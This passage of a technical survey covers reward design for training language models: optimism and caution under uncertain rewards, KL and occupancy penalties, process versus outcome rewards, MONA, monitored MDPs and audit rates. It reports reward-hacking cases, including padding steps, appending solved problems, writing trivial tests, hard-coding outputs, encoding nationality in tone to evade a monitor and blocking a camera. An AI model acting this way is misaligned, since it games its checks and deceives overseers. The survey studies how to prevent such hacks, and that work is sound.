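where the ỹᵢ are the reference policy's answers so far and α sets the strength of the optimism. The extra term lowers the probability of answers that the reference policy already gives. Where many comparisons show that such an answer is good, the DPO loss outweighs this push, so probability moves mostly towards answers with few labels. If those answers are good, the policy has found something better. If they are bad, the next labels will show it.

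Xie and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best value grows roughly as C/ε², where C measures how well a single collection of sample answers could cover everything the candidate policies might write. In the two-answer example, C is at most 2, however small β is. The proof assumes that the trainer finds the exact minimum of an objective that may have many local minima, and they expect finding it to get harder as β shrinks. In a preliminary experiment, XPO performed as well as other versions of DPO while using significantly less preference data.

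Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, put both halves of the rule into one objective. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward function r that minimises

ℓ(r) − sαJ*(r).

Here ℓ(r) measures how badly r explains the comparisons, and J*(r) is the highest reward any policy could get, after the KL penalty, if r were true. The sign s is +1 if new labels arrive during training and −1 if the dataset is fixed. Suppose the labels fit B = 0.80 and B = 0.20 about equally well. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy would get 0.80 from B in the first case and 0.60 from A in the second. VPO therefore uses B = 0.80 when s = +1 and B = 0.20 when s = −1.

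Adding 10 to every reward would raise J* without changing any comparison between answers, so Cen and colleagues require the average reward under a fixed calibration policy to be zero. The extra term then reduces to the average log-probability that the policy being trained assigns to the calibration policy's answers. The optimistic version of the method lowers this average, much as XPO does, and the cautious version raises it.

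In simulated choice problems, the optimistic version lost slightly more than a method without optimism over the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. With fixed data, the cautious version consistently came closer to the best policy than plain fitting. Cen and colleagues also report that the cautious version performed well against DPO on multiple-choice science questions. Their bound on the optimistic version's total loss grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, but unlike XPO's bound, it contains a factor that rises exponentially as β falls.

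The sign s in VPO can also be wrong. Cen and colleagues allow the labels to come from a scoring model instead of a person. If that model is frozen, s is still +1 because new labels keep arriving, but the labels repeat the model's errors. Optimism then helps the policy find those errors. The sign should depend on whether the labels are trustworthy as well as whether they are new.

### Overoptimization and the KL penalty

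The classic picture of what happens without new evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). In that experiment, a large reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. As a policy moved away from its starting point to raise a small model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For policies that pick the best of n samples, the large model's score roughly followed

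d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the score peaks at d = 5 and is back where it started at d = 10. The language models in that experiment are long out of date, but the rise and fall is still what people mean by overoptimization.

A KL penalty keeps the policy from moving too far along such a curve, but it applies to every departure from the reference policy, including those where the reward is well known. It is also surprisingly small for rare answers. If the reference policy gives an answer with probability q, the penalty for always giving that answer is β log(1/q), which is 6.9β for a one-in-a-thousand answer and only 13.8β for a one-in-a-million answer. Suppose a one-in-a-million exploit gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0. At β = 0.05, the best policy under the penalty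 uses the exploit 99.8% of the time.

### Penalties on visited states

An agent that steers slightly differently at every step has almost the same action probabilities as before, but it may end up somewhere the reference policy never goes. *Correlated Proxies*, the source of the definition of hacking that starts from a reference policy, therefore penalises distance in visited states. Its method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), uses the occupancy μ(s, a), the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. ORPO maximises

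average observed reward − λ√χ², with χ² = Σ μ²/μ_ref − 1,

where μ_ref is the occupancy of the reference policy. The strength λ is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the observed reward and r is now its correlation with the intended reward, both measured on the reference policy's behaviour. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty.

This penalty is much larger for rare behaviour. If each answer counts as a single action, the penalty for always giving a one-in-a-thousand answer is about 32λ, and for a one-in-a-million answer it is about 1,000λ.

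### Planning for the worst reward

ORPO still starts from a single observed reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation r with the observed one on the reference policy's behaviour. They then look for the policy that does best under the worst of these functions. If all rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, a policy's worst case is

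rP − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − P²),

where P is its average observed reward. If the intended reward is among those considered, the policy beats the reference policy by at least this amount. Subtracting P² removes the part of the change that simply follows the observed reward, so the penalty falls only on the rest.

In the programming task, suppose the reference policy passes the tests in half of its attempts, and 1% of all attempts pass by listing the expected outputs. After scaling, a pass is worth +1 and a failure −1. A policy that always passes but keeps the same mix of passing methods has P = 1 and χ² = 1, so the penalty is zero and its guaranteed gain is r. Cheating rises only from 1% to 2% of attempts. A policy that always cheats also has P = 1, but its χ² is 99. Even with r = 0.9, its worst-case gain is 0.9 − 0.436 × 9.90 ≈ −3.4.

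The same numbers apply if the cheat is instead an excellent new algorithm that the reference policy uses 1% of the time. Always using the algorithm also has a worst case of −3.4, and the correlation would have to exceed 0.995 for the worst case to be positive. The correlation puts no limit on how bad a method could be if the reference policy never uses it, so the guarantee does not apply to such methods. Worst-case training can make the reference policy's successes more common, but it does not distinguish discoveries from exploits.

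Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and tomato watering, and on a language model. In the traffic simulation, the observed reward measured vehicle speed, while the intended reward measured commuting time. Their method did better in the worst case, but that is what it optimises. They describe its performance on the intended reward only as competitive. Their scores exclude trajectories that entered states unknown to the reference policy, and they report separately how often these states occurred.

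The main practical difficulty is choosing r, because the designer cannot measure it without the intended reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. For designers who can list the features that matter, they also offer a less conservative version in which the adversary may change only the weights on those features. This version's advantage shrank when the intended reward included a feature missing from the list.

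### Disagreement as a warning

Distance is a crude measure of uncertainty, and an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately, gives a more direct one. If five models score B at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, a cautious trainer can use the lowest score or subtract a multiple of the spread from the average. An unfamiliar answer keeps its score if the models agree on it, so ensembles can allow more exploration than a distance penalty.

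Ensembles fail when their models share an error. The nine language-model judges often did, and together they provided only about two independent votes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. In the language-model test by Liu and colleagues, an ensemble improved only a little on the reference policy's intended reward.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two kinds of disagreement. With the settings used in the experiments, the score of an action is

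μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h),

where μ is now the average of several value estimates, σ_m is their spread and σ_h is the spread of the annotators' ratings. If the ranges for A and B are all of one kind, A scores 0.60 / 1.05 ≈ 0.57 and B scores 0.50 / 1.30 ≈ 0.38.

Singha tested this in small grids containing a goal with a reward of 10 and traps that gave a false reward of 4. On the smallest grid, an ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode by the end of training, while the cautious agent almost never did. However, the cautious agent settled on the goal only around episode 400 of 500. Singha concedes that the discount may suppress useful exploration in fields such as scientific discovery.

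These results are weak evidence for the method. One of the three simulated annotators was five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so the annotators' disagreement showed the agent where the traps were. The figures also conflict. For the largest grid, one table gives 10 trap visits in the last 100 episodes and another gives 274. On the smallest grid, the cautious agent's true return was −4.0, exactly the penalty for 40 steps without reaching the goal, but its observed return of 9.1 suggests that the agent reached the goal.

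When an action's value is negative, the formula's discount for uncertainty wrongly raises its score. An action worth −1 scores −1 if its value is certain, but −0.5 if its uncertainty is 1. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values.

### Where the rule is weak

The rule assumes that an overseer can tell what kind of uncertainty a score has. Uncertainty from having too few labels shrinks as more arrive, but uncertainty from disagreement over an ambiguous question may never shrink. An optimistic agent that treats the two alike will keep returning to ambiguous questions, just as a curious agent keeps watching a noisy television. The same mistake makes a pessimistic agent reject useful answers for little added protection, since a policy cannot learn to exploit purely random errors. Optimism should therefore depend only on the uncertainty that labels can reduce,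 and caution on the risk of systematic error.

In practice, nobody can measure these separately with much confidence. The sorting program with one bug and the program that lists the expected outputs are both unusual, so ensemble members might disagree equally about both. They might also wrongly agree on a high score for the second, in which case a penalty based on disagreement would have no effect and only a distance penalty would restrain the policy.

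Fresh labels can also err systematically. The guarantees for XPO and VPO assume that people's comparisons follow the true reward apart from random noise. Suppose instead that B is a persuasive kind of answer, and that a share e of the cases labelled 0.80 are really worth 0.20. After a good label, B is worth 0.80 − 0.60e on average, which beats A only if e is below one third. More labels of the same kind would make matters worse, because they might narrow the estimate to 0.80, give or take 0.05, and then the pessimist would pick B as well.

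An overseer can reduce the damage by using optimism to choose which answers experts label and caution to choose which answers training reinforces. The policy can produce a few examples of B for expert review while training continues to favour A. This keeps m small in the earlier formula, so the policy makes only a few attempts at B before the overseer learns how good B is.

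## How often to give feedback

In the example with options A and B, trying B was worthwhile only if the label came soon enough. People use "frequency of feedback" to mean this delay, how many steps of an attempt carry a reward, or how often the agent can change its behaviour. An overseer can set each separately. For example, a coding agent might see test results after every edit but earn a reward only for the finished program, while its policy changes only when the trainer updates the weights.

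More frequent feedback can be worse. Economists have shown that frequent reports can weaken incentives when the reports are noisy. Language models rewarded for every step have also learned to write steps that score well without solving the problem.

### Pooling noisy checks

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, studied partners who repeatedly work together and see only noisy signs of each other's effort. They compared three changes: lowering the interest rate (how heavily the partners discount the future), shortening the period over which actions stay fixed, and shortening the delay before the partners see accumulated information. The three changes are equivalent if the partners can observe each other's effort perfectly. When they can't, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but shortening either the period or the delay makes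 it harder when the interest rate is small.

One noisy check is weak evidence of whether the agent made an effort. Suppose a check passes 80% of the time if the agent makes an effort and 60% if it shirks. A failure is then only twice as likely if the agent shirks. If the principal instead waits for 25 checks and penalises the agent for 17 passes or fewer, an agent that makes an effort gets the penalty about 11% of the time and one that shirks gets it about 85% of the time. The penalty is therefore nearly eight times as likely if the agent shirks.

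Better evidence means fewer mistaken penalties. In a closely related model, Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, calculate what these mistakes cost. If effort triggers the penalty with probability p, shirking triggers it with probability q, and shirking gains the agent g per period, the best arrangement falls short of full cooperation by

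pg / (q − p).

With single checks this is 0.2g / 0.2 = g. With 25 pooled checks it is only about 0.15g.

That saving assumes that the agent either works on all 25 checks or shirks on all of them. If effort lowers the agent's payoff by 1 per check, a penalty of 34 is then enough to deter shirking. But an agent that can change its behaviour from check to check might shirk just once. This saves it 1 in effort and raises its chance of a penalty by only 2 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.68. The penalty has to rise to about 50 to prevent this, and an honest agent then loses 5.5 on average over the 25 checks instead of 3.7. Penalising each failure separately would still be much worse for the honest agent, which would lose 25.

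The principal also has to hide the running score. An agent that knows it already has 18 passes can safely shirk on the remaining checks, and one that knows it already has 8 failures can't lose anything more by shirking.

How often to check also depends on whether the events being checked for are good or bad. Suppose accidents happen in 5% of weeks with careful work and 10% with careless work. An accident is twice as likely with careless work, and this ratio hardly changes if the principal checks more often. Now suppose breakthroughs happen in 10% of weeks if the agent works and 5% if it shirks. A week without a breakthrough is only 1.06 times as likely if the agent shirks, and a day without one about 1.01 times. After twenty weeks without a breakthrough, the ratio is almost 3. Fudenberg and Levine show that as the interval between checks shrinks to zero, rare bad events can still support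 some cooperation, but rare good events cannot. Successful exploration is usually a rare good event, so it is poorly suited to frequent checks.

### When to hold a review

Waiting until the end also has a drawback, because an agent needs results along the way in order to explore, as Manso found. Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Midterm Review*, give a different reason to look early. In their model, a review is valuable when pay is capped, because the principal can then use the remaining work as part of the reward. If the principal can pay bonuses of any size, one large final bonus is enough and the review is useless.

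Suppose effort adds 1 to output per month and costs the agent c, while chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 per month. After h months, the average outputs with and without effort differ by √h standard deviations. The best pass mark makes a bonus more likely under effort by

2Φ(√h / 2) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Over four months this is 68 percentage points, so a final bonus has to be at least 4c / 0.68 ≈ 5.9c to motivate the work. Over two months it is 52 points, and the bonus has to be only 3.8c. A cap of 5c therefore rules out motivating four months of effort with a final bonus, but it is enough for either half on its own.

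The best review sorts the agent's results into at most four groups. The principal dismisses the agent without pay for the worst results and sets a difficult target for the next group. Better results earn an easier target, and the very best may earn the maximum payment at once, after which the agent stops working. An extremely early review does harm because the principal would be rewarding luck. After a hundredth of a month, effort has moved output by only a tenth of a standard deviation. A very late review gives better information but leaves little remaining work for the principal to use as a reward.

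What the review measures also matters. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) describes a student who has a 90% chance of passing a midterm presentation if they make an early effort, which costs them 1.8, and no chance otherwise. A student who passes is certain to succeed. A student who fails the midterm still has a 10% chance of success, which rises to 80% with further effort costing 2. The teacher gains 5 if the student succeeds.

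If the teacher pays only for final success, the payment must be at least 2.22, and the teacher nets about 2.53. Paying 2 for passing the presentation instead raises the teacher's net to 2.75. A pass is better evidence of early effort than final success is, because the student sometimes succeeds without that effort.

Zhang and Fang find that paying the agent midway through a project helps only if the intermediate result carries information about the agent's earlier choice. If it shows only whether the project has been lucky, the principal can gain by stopping bad projects but not by paying for good ones. If the final result already identifies the intermediate one, neither stopping nor paying midway helps.

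### What carries over to training

There is less need to pool feedback deliberately in training because the trainer does it automatically. The weights stay fixed while the policy produces a batch of attempts, and the update combines the evidence from all of them. With 25 attempts of each kind, pass rates of 80% and 60% differ by about 1.6 standard errors. With 2,500 of each, they differ by about 16. An attempt wrongly scored zero adds noise to the update, whereas a mistaken judgment of a person can end a partnership or cost them a bonus.

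Replacing 25 separate rewards with one joint verdict would do harm, because GRPO learns from differences between attempts and the joint verdict would hide them. The warning about the running score does apply within a single rollout. If the agent can see that it has already earned its full reward, further work earns it nothing, so the overseer may want to show it information about the task but not its score.

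The review model also applies only partly, because the only thing a policy gains from being allowed to continue is reward later in the same rollout. Judging an attempt after its first few steps is still a mistake, because early results are weak evidence of whether an unfamiliar method will work.

### Rewarding steps or results

An outcome reward scores only the final result, while a process reward scores each step. *The Critical Horizon*, a 2026 paper on inspection, describes supervision between these two, which labels every k-th step. With k = 1, almost all steps are labeled, and with k as large as the number of steps in the attempt, none are.

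Process rewards could improve credit assignment, the task of identifying which steps deserve credit or blame. If a ten-step proof goes wrong at the eighth step, a process reward can penalise that step without penalising the first seven.

The best-known early evidence comes from Lightman and colleagues (2023), who found that reward models for mathematical reasoning worked significantly better when they learned from feedback on every step (cited in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, 2026). Their dataset, PRM800K, contains people's judgements of individual steps, though according to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of its labels are wrong.

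Developers mostly used such process reward models to choose the best of many finished answers. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Stop Summation*. On a set of competition problems, accuracy was 42.4% for a single attempt, 57.4% when taking the most common answer, and 62.6% when the model chose the best of 1,024. Using these models in training is a harder test, because the policy changes in whatever way raises its score. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts.

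Outcome rewards can also act like step rewards. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent, under mild assumptions, to a method with its own step rewards. Suppose four of eight attempts begin with the same substitution and three of them succeed, while the other four begin with the same guess and only one succeeds. Each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages sum to +2 for the substitution and −2 for the guess, although nobody scored either step. This works only where attempts overlap, so it helps little late in long, varied attempts.

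### When the final result is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much data a learner loses by seeing only total rewards. They consider a fixed collection of n attempts, each with H steps. Their method fits a reward to each step so that the sums match the observed totals. If two attempts differ only in one step and one total is 0.2 higher, the difference belongs to that step. When the method then evaluates a new policy, its error is at most of the order of

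H^(3/2) √(C/n),

ignoring a logarithmic factor. C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the old policy take any particular action in any particular state.

Earlier analyses often compared the probabilities of whole attempts, which can differ far more. Suppose the old policy chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the state is just the step number. A policy that always takes the same action takes it twice as often as the old policy did, so C = 2, but it produces the whole sequence about a million times as often. The theorem therefore removes what looked like an exponential disadvantage of outcome rewards.

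That reassurance does not apply directly to language models, because if the state is all the text so far, two attempts that differ in an early word never reach the same state again. C then becomes essentially the ratio for whole attempts, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extended the question to agents that collect their own data by exploring. The number of attempts their optimistic algorithm needs to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as CH³/ε², where C measures how well one mixture of experience can cover the candidate policies, as it did for XPO. Comparable methods with step rewards need fewer attempts, but only by about a factor of H. The algorithm has to estimate rewards and future values together, because an agent that fits the rewards first and then explores can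 get stuck and never collect the evidence that would correct its reward estimates.

Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which outcome rewards fail badly. The learner knows how actions lead to states, but the reward depends on d unknown numbers. Existing methods need about d²/ε² attempts when they get a reward for each step, but any method that gets only the total needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially in d. The two theorems are compatible because C must also be exponentially large in this problem. So outcome rewards are enough when a modest range of experience covers the alternatives, but can require impractically many attempts when it doesn't.

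Trainers can also derive step rewards from outcomes by measuring how often continuations from each step succeed, as in the star-graph experiments. Jia and colleagues prove that using this success rate directly as the reward can favour the wrong policy. Suppose the success rate is 0.4 at the start. Step X raises it to 0.6, and the best step after X raises it to 0.9. Step Y lowers it to 0.2, but the best step after Y makes success certain. The total reward is 1.5 for the route through X and 1.2 for the route through Y, so the worse route gets the higher reward.

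Rewarding the change in the success rate solves this. X then earns 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and Y earns −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. The intermediate values cancel, as they did with potentials, so each total is the final success rate minus the initial 0.4. Each change is the step's advantage under the policy that supplies the continuations, and rewarding accurate advantages of any policy leaves the best policy unchanged.

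### How step rewards pay for padding

A process reward model usually scores each step for correctness, and restating the problem is always correct. If training adds up the scores, a policy can therefore get a higher total by writing more steps. The table compares a sound five-step solution with two padded attempts. Each good step scores 0.90, each restatement 0.95 and the wrong step 0.05.

| Attempt | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
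|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five good steps | 4.50 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Five good steps, ten restatements | 14.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Twenty restatements, one wrong step | 19.05 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The third attempt is useless but gets the highest sum, and even its average is higher than the sound solution's. The product catches the error but also penalises genuine solutions for being long.

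Cheng and colleagues give a real example from training, in which three planning steps precede six steps of a flawed solution. The second column shows the process model's scores, the third shows the usual training signal (the sum of the scores from that step onwards), and the last shows their alternative.

| Step | Score | Summed signal | Minimum-based signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
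| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing strongly reinforces planning and discourages solving. The policies that Cheng and colleagues trained this way learned to plan without solving anything, and training collapsed almost from the start.

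Their alternative makes an attempt worth as much as its worst step. It multiplies each score r_i by the weight

exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T),

which is largest for the lowest scores, and then sums as before. As T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. The table uses T = 1, and even there every signal is negative, with the largest penalty at the first wrong step.

With this change, training on process scores needed only about 30% as many steps to match the performance of training on checked answers. The best model also used checked answers for a tenth of the data, and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

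Using the minimum step score also rewards writing fewer steps. If the process model wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, a sound ten-step solution passes only 60% of the time, while the same solution written as one long step passes 95% of the time. Cheng and colleagues observed policies that wrote everything as a single step, and others that wrote no steps at all, though this incentive may not have been the cause.

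### Process models under pressure

Other experiments have found similar exploits. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained on a supervised process model's scores collapsed around iteration 30 and began to give empty answers. In another run, the empty answers disappeared, but the policy put its entire solution into one long step. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that policies trained on the overall verdicts of two process models reached a perfect training reward within 50 to 100 steps, while their accuracy fell almost to zero. Some policies earned full reward by attempting the given problem, then appending a different, already solved one.

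*PAPO* (2026) describes a policy that ended with 2.4% accuracy on a set of olympiad problems after training on process scores alone. When it could not solve a hard problem, it wrote a short, tidy solution to an easy one. Gupta and Joshi cite another run in which 43% of the gain in process reward disappeared when someone rephrased the policy's answers, so a large part of the gain had come from style.

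An agent can also pad its attempts with extra actions. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on an outcome reward plus a fixed-weight process reward for each turn. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. By the end, 44.1% of attempts ran out of room before delivering a video, compared with 0.3% under the outcome reward alone.

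Process rewards can still help despite these failures. Reducing the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the video agent's decline. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three of its four task types, barely above the 0.559 it reached with outcome rewards alone. On the fourth, its gain over the untrained model was 0.141, compared with 0.050. A process-aware version of one of the *ScalePRM* rewards also beat training on the true answers. *PAPO* uses process scores only to compare correct attempts with each other, so a wrong answer gains nothing from tidy reasoning. Hu and colleagues restricted their diversity reward in a similar way.

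*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does the reverse and uses the process model only when every attempt in a group fails. Groups with both successes and failures are trained with ordinary GRPO. When all the attempts fail, each step is credited with the sum of the process model's scores for that step and all later ones, and this sum is compared with the average over all steps in the group. Such groups are common. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of one set of mathematics problems and 82.9% of a harder set, and one pass of GRPO training reduced these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%. Agrawal and colleagues report that their method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for this model and 12% for a larger one.

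They argue that the method resists gaming, but they prove only that adding the same amount to every step's sum in a group, or multiplying every sum by the same factor, changes nothing. One padded attempt among seven short ones still gets larger sums than the others, so the policy could learn to pad. The method also depends most on the process model for harder problems, where the model's scores matched the correctness of answers much less well and many correct solutions scored low. The gate protects only problems that the policy sometimes solves, so the process model's scores still guide training on those it never solves.

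### Rewarding each step for approval

All these methods still let later rewards reinforce earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to stop that. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An agent trained this way chooses each action a in state s to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. No reward from a later step enters the sum. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer thinks promising in advance.

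MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later false reward. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A thorough set of tests scores 1.0 for correctness, and the agent's program then passes 60% of them. A set of trivial tests scores 0.95, and a bad program passes them all. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to write trivial tests because their total reward is 1.95, compared with 1.6 for thorough ones. MONA trains the first step only on the score for the tests themselves, so the agent learns to write thorough ones. If both sets scored 1.0, the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

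Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, using a test-quality score that ignored how much of the problem the tests covered. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests and earned high observed reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA agents, trained with the same scores, earned less observed reward and wrote better programs. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to program badly at the start so that training had something to improve.

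In a second task, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the simulated data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide on the loan. MONA agents reached about the best score possible without using nationality. The monitor probably mattered little, since one run that mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality gave much the same result.

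In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so an agent that obstructs the camera can score twice. An agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in one block as intended, while an agent with a long enough horizon learned to obstruct the camera. Adding noise to the overseer's foresight made the one-step agent less reliable, but some intermediate horizon still gave good results without the agent obstructing the camera.

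The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the agent finish the episode. The hidden signals came back because the frozen copy responded to them. This conflicts with the advice from Jia and colleagues, whose step rewards come from such continuations. Their theorem assumes that the outcome reward is correct, in which case continuations give good step rewards. If the outcome reward can be gamed, continuations pass the error back to earlier steps.

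MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. When the agent writes the program, it can still hard-code the expected outputs. It also still has an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. In January 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

MONA limits exploration because it gives a strategy no extra reward for merit that appears only later, whether the strategy is a discovery or a hack. An overseer who understands why an experiment is informative can still approve it before the result is known, as with the caterpillar's trip to the bush. But Farquhar and colleagues concede that AlphaGo's 37th move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way, because a human overseer would be unlikely to have approved it in advance.

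## Where to spend a limited number of trusted checks

A trusted check is an evaluation that closely matches the intended reward but takes a lot of time or money, such as an expert's review of a program. Finished work is often easier to judge than a plan. For example, an overseer who would not have approved AlphaGo's 37th move in advance could still see afterwards that it had helped to win the game. But judging finished work can still take an expert hours. An overseer who can make only a few trusted checks has to decide which attempts to check, and the policy may learn to exploit any pattern in those choices.

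### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that chooses when to observe its reward and incurs a penalty each time it does. In a clinical trial, for example, the reward is the patient's outcome, which takes expensive medical tests to measure. Every action's reward counts toward the agent's total, including the rewards it doesn't observe.

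In the earlier example of options A and B, trying B gained the agent 9.8 on average if the label arrived right after the first of 100 attempts. The agent should therefore give up at most that much to see B's reward once, and nothing to see A's, which it already knows.

In longer tasks, a reward is worth observing only if it could change a decision. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, relate the problem of choosing which rewards to observe to the Bayes-adaptive MDP. In their "Early Fork" example, every later reward affects the value of the first choice, so the agent should observe them all. If two routes shared their first ten steps, the rewards on those steps could not affect which route was better, so observing them would be a waste.

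### Why optimism fails

A monitored Markov decision process generalises this by adding a monitor with its own states, actions and penalties, such as a camera that the agent can switch on. After each step, the agent sees either the true reward or nothing. It still has to maximise the total reward, including rewards it does not see. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) contrasts this model with the better-known partially observable MDP, which hides part of the environment's state instead of the reward.

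*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent's starting point and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what the coins are worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that every untried option is excellent and lowers its estimate when the reward disappoints. If it takes the small coin without pushing the button, it doesn't see the reward, so its estimate stays high and it keeps taking that coin, which is closer than the large one. It never pushes the button, because it already expects the best from both coins and knows that pushing carries a penalty.

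An agent that acts on one plausible guess about the world at a time fails for the same reason. The best plan under any guess never includes pushing the button, because an agent that knew what the coins were worth would never push it.

Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from the reward estimates. Their agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state. If N is the smallest count and t the number of steps so far, the agent explores whenever log t / N exceeds a fixed threshold, and otherwise acts on its reward estimates. With a threshold of 1, it needs to have tried every action in every state seven times by step 1,000 and 14 times by step 1,000,000, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time. To reach the least-tried action, it uses a separate value function trained on a reward of 1 for getting there, which the agent can see even when the monitor is off.

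The experiments used small grids with several coins worth 0.1 and one worth 1. One monitor hid non-zero rewards half the time. With the other four, the agent had to ask to see rewards, push a button, find the one available expert or complete a sequence of penalized actions. Optimism was the best method in deterministic grids with visible rewards, but it settled on worse policies when non-zero rewards were randomly hidden half the time. Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. The method doesn't transfer directly to language models because they cannot try every action in every state.

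### Rewards that stay hidden

Some rewards may never be visible, in which case an optimist would keep trying to see them forever. The algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. Because this would also discourage the agent from looking, it sets aside some episodes for seeing new rewards. In those episodes, the agent's bonus depends on an upper estimate of the chance that one more try will reveal the reward. After n failed tries, the estimate is

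1 − e^(−β/n),

where β sets the level of confidence. With β = 3, it is 95% after one failure, about 10% after 30 and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually gives up. This puts the earlier rule into practice, with optimism where a label may follow and caution elsewhere.

In one test, some cells had a hidden reward of −10, and the monitor, when switched on, revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells and reach the goal, while the 2024 method kept visiting them. The new algorithm did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. When the agent knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of steps the agent spends acting poorly, which is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward.

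These algorithms assume a truthful monitor, meaning that the agent may not observe a reward but never observes a false one. But in training, the ordinary verifier usually still scores an unchecked attempt, and that score is false if the attempt is an exploit.

### How often to audit

Suppose an exploit earns 1 unless an audit catches it, in which case it earns −L. If the overseer audits each passing attempt with probability a, the exploit earns on average

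(1 − a) − aL = 1 − a(1 + L).

An honest attempt succeeds with probability q and earns 1 if it does, so it earns q on average. Exploiting does not pay when

a ≥ (1 − q) / (1 + L).

The table gives the lowest sufficient audit rate. With L = 0, the audit only cancels the false reward.

| Honest success rate | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 4% |
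| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 1% |

Passes on hard tasks need the highest audit rate because honest work earns the least reward on those tasks. Hard tasks may still need fewer audits in total, since few attempts pass. If 1% of attempts are exploits and L = 1, the overseer audits 45% of passes at q = 0.1, which is about 5% of all attempts. At q = 0.6 it audits 20% of passes, or about 12% of all attempts.

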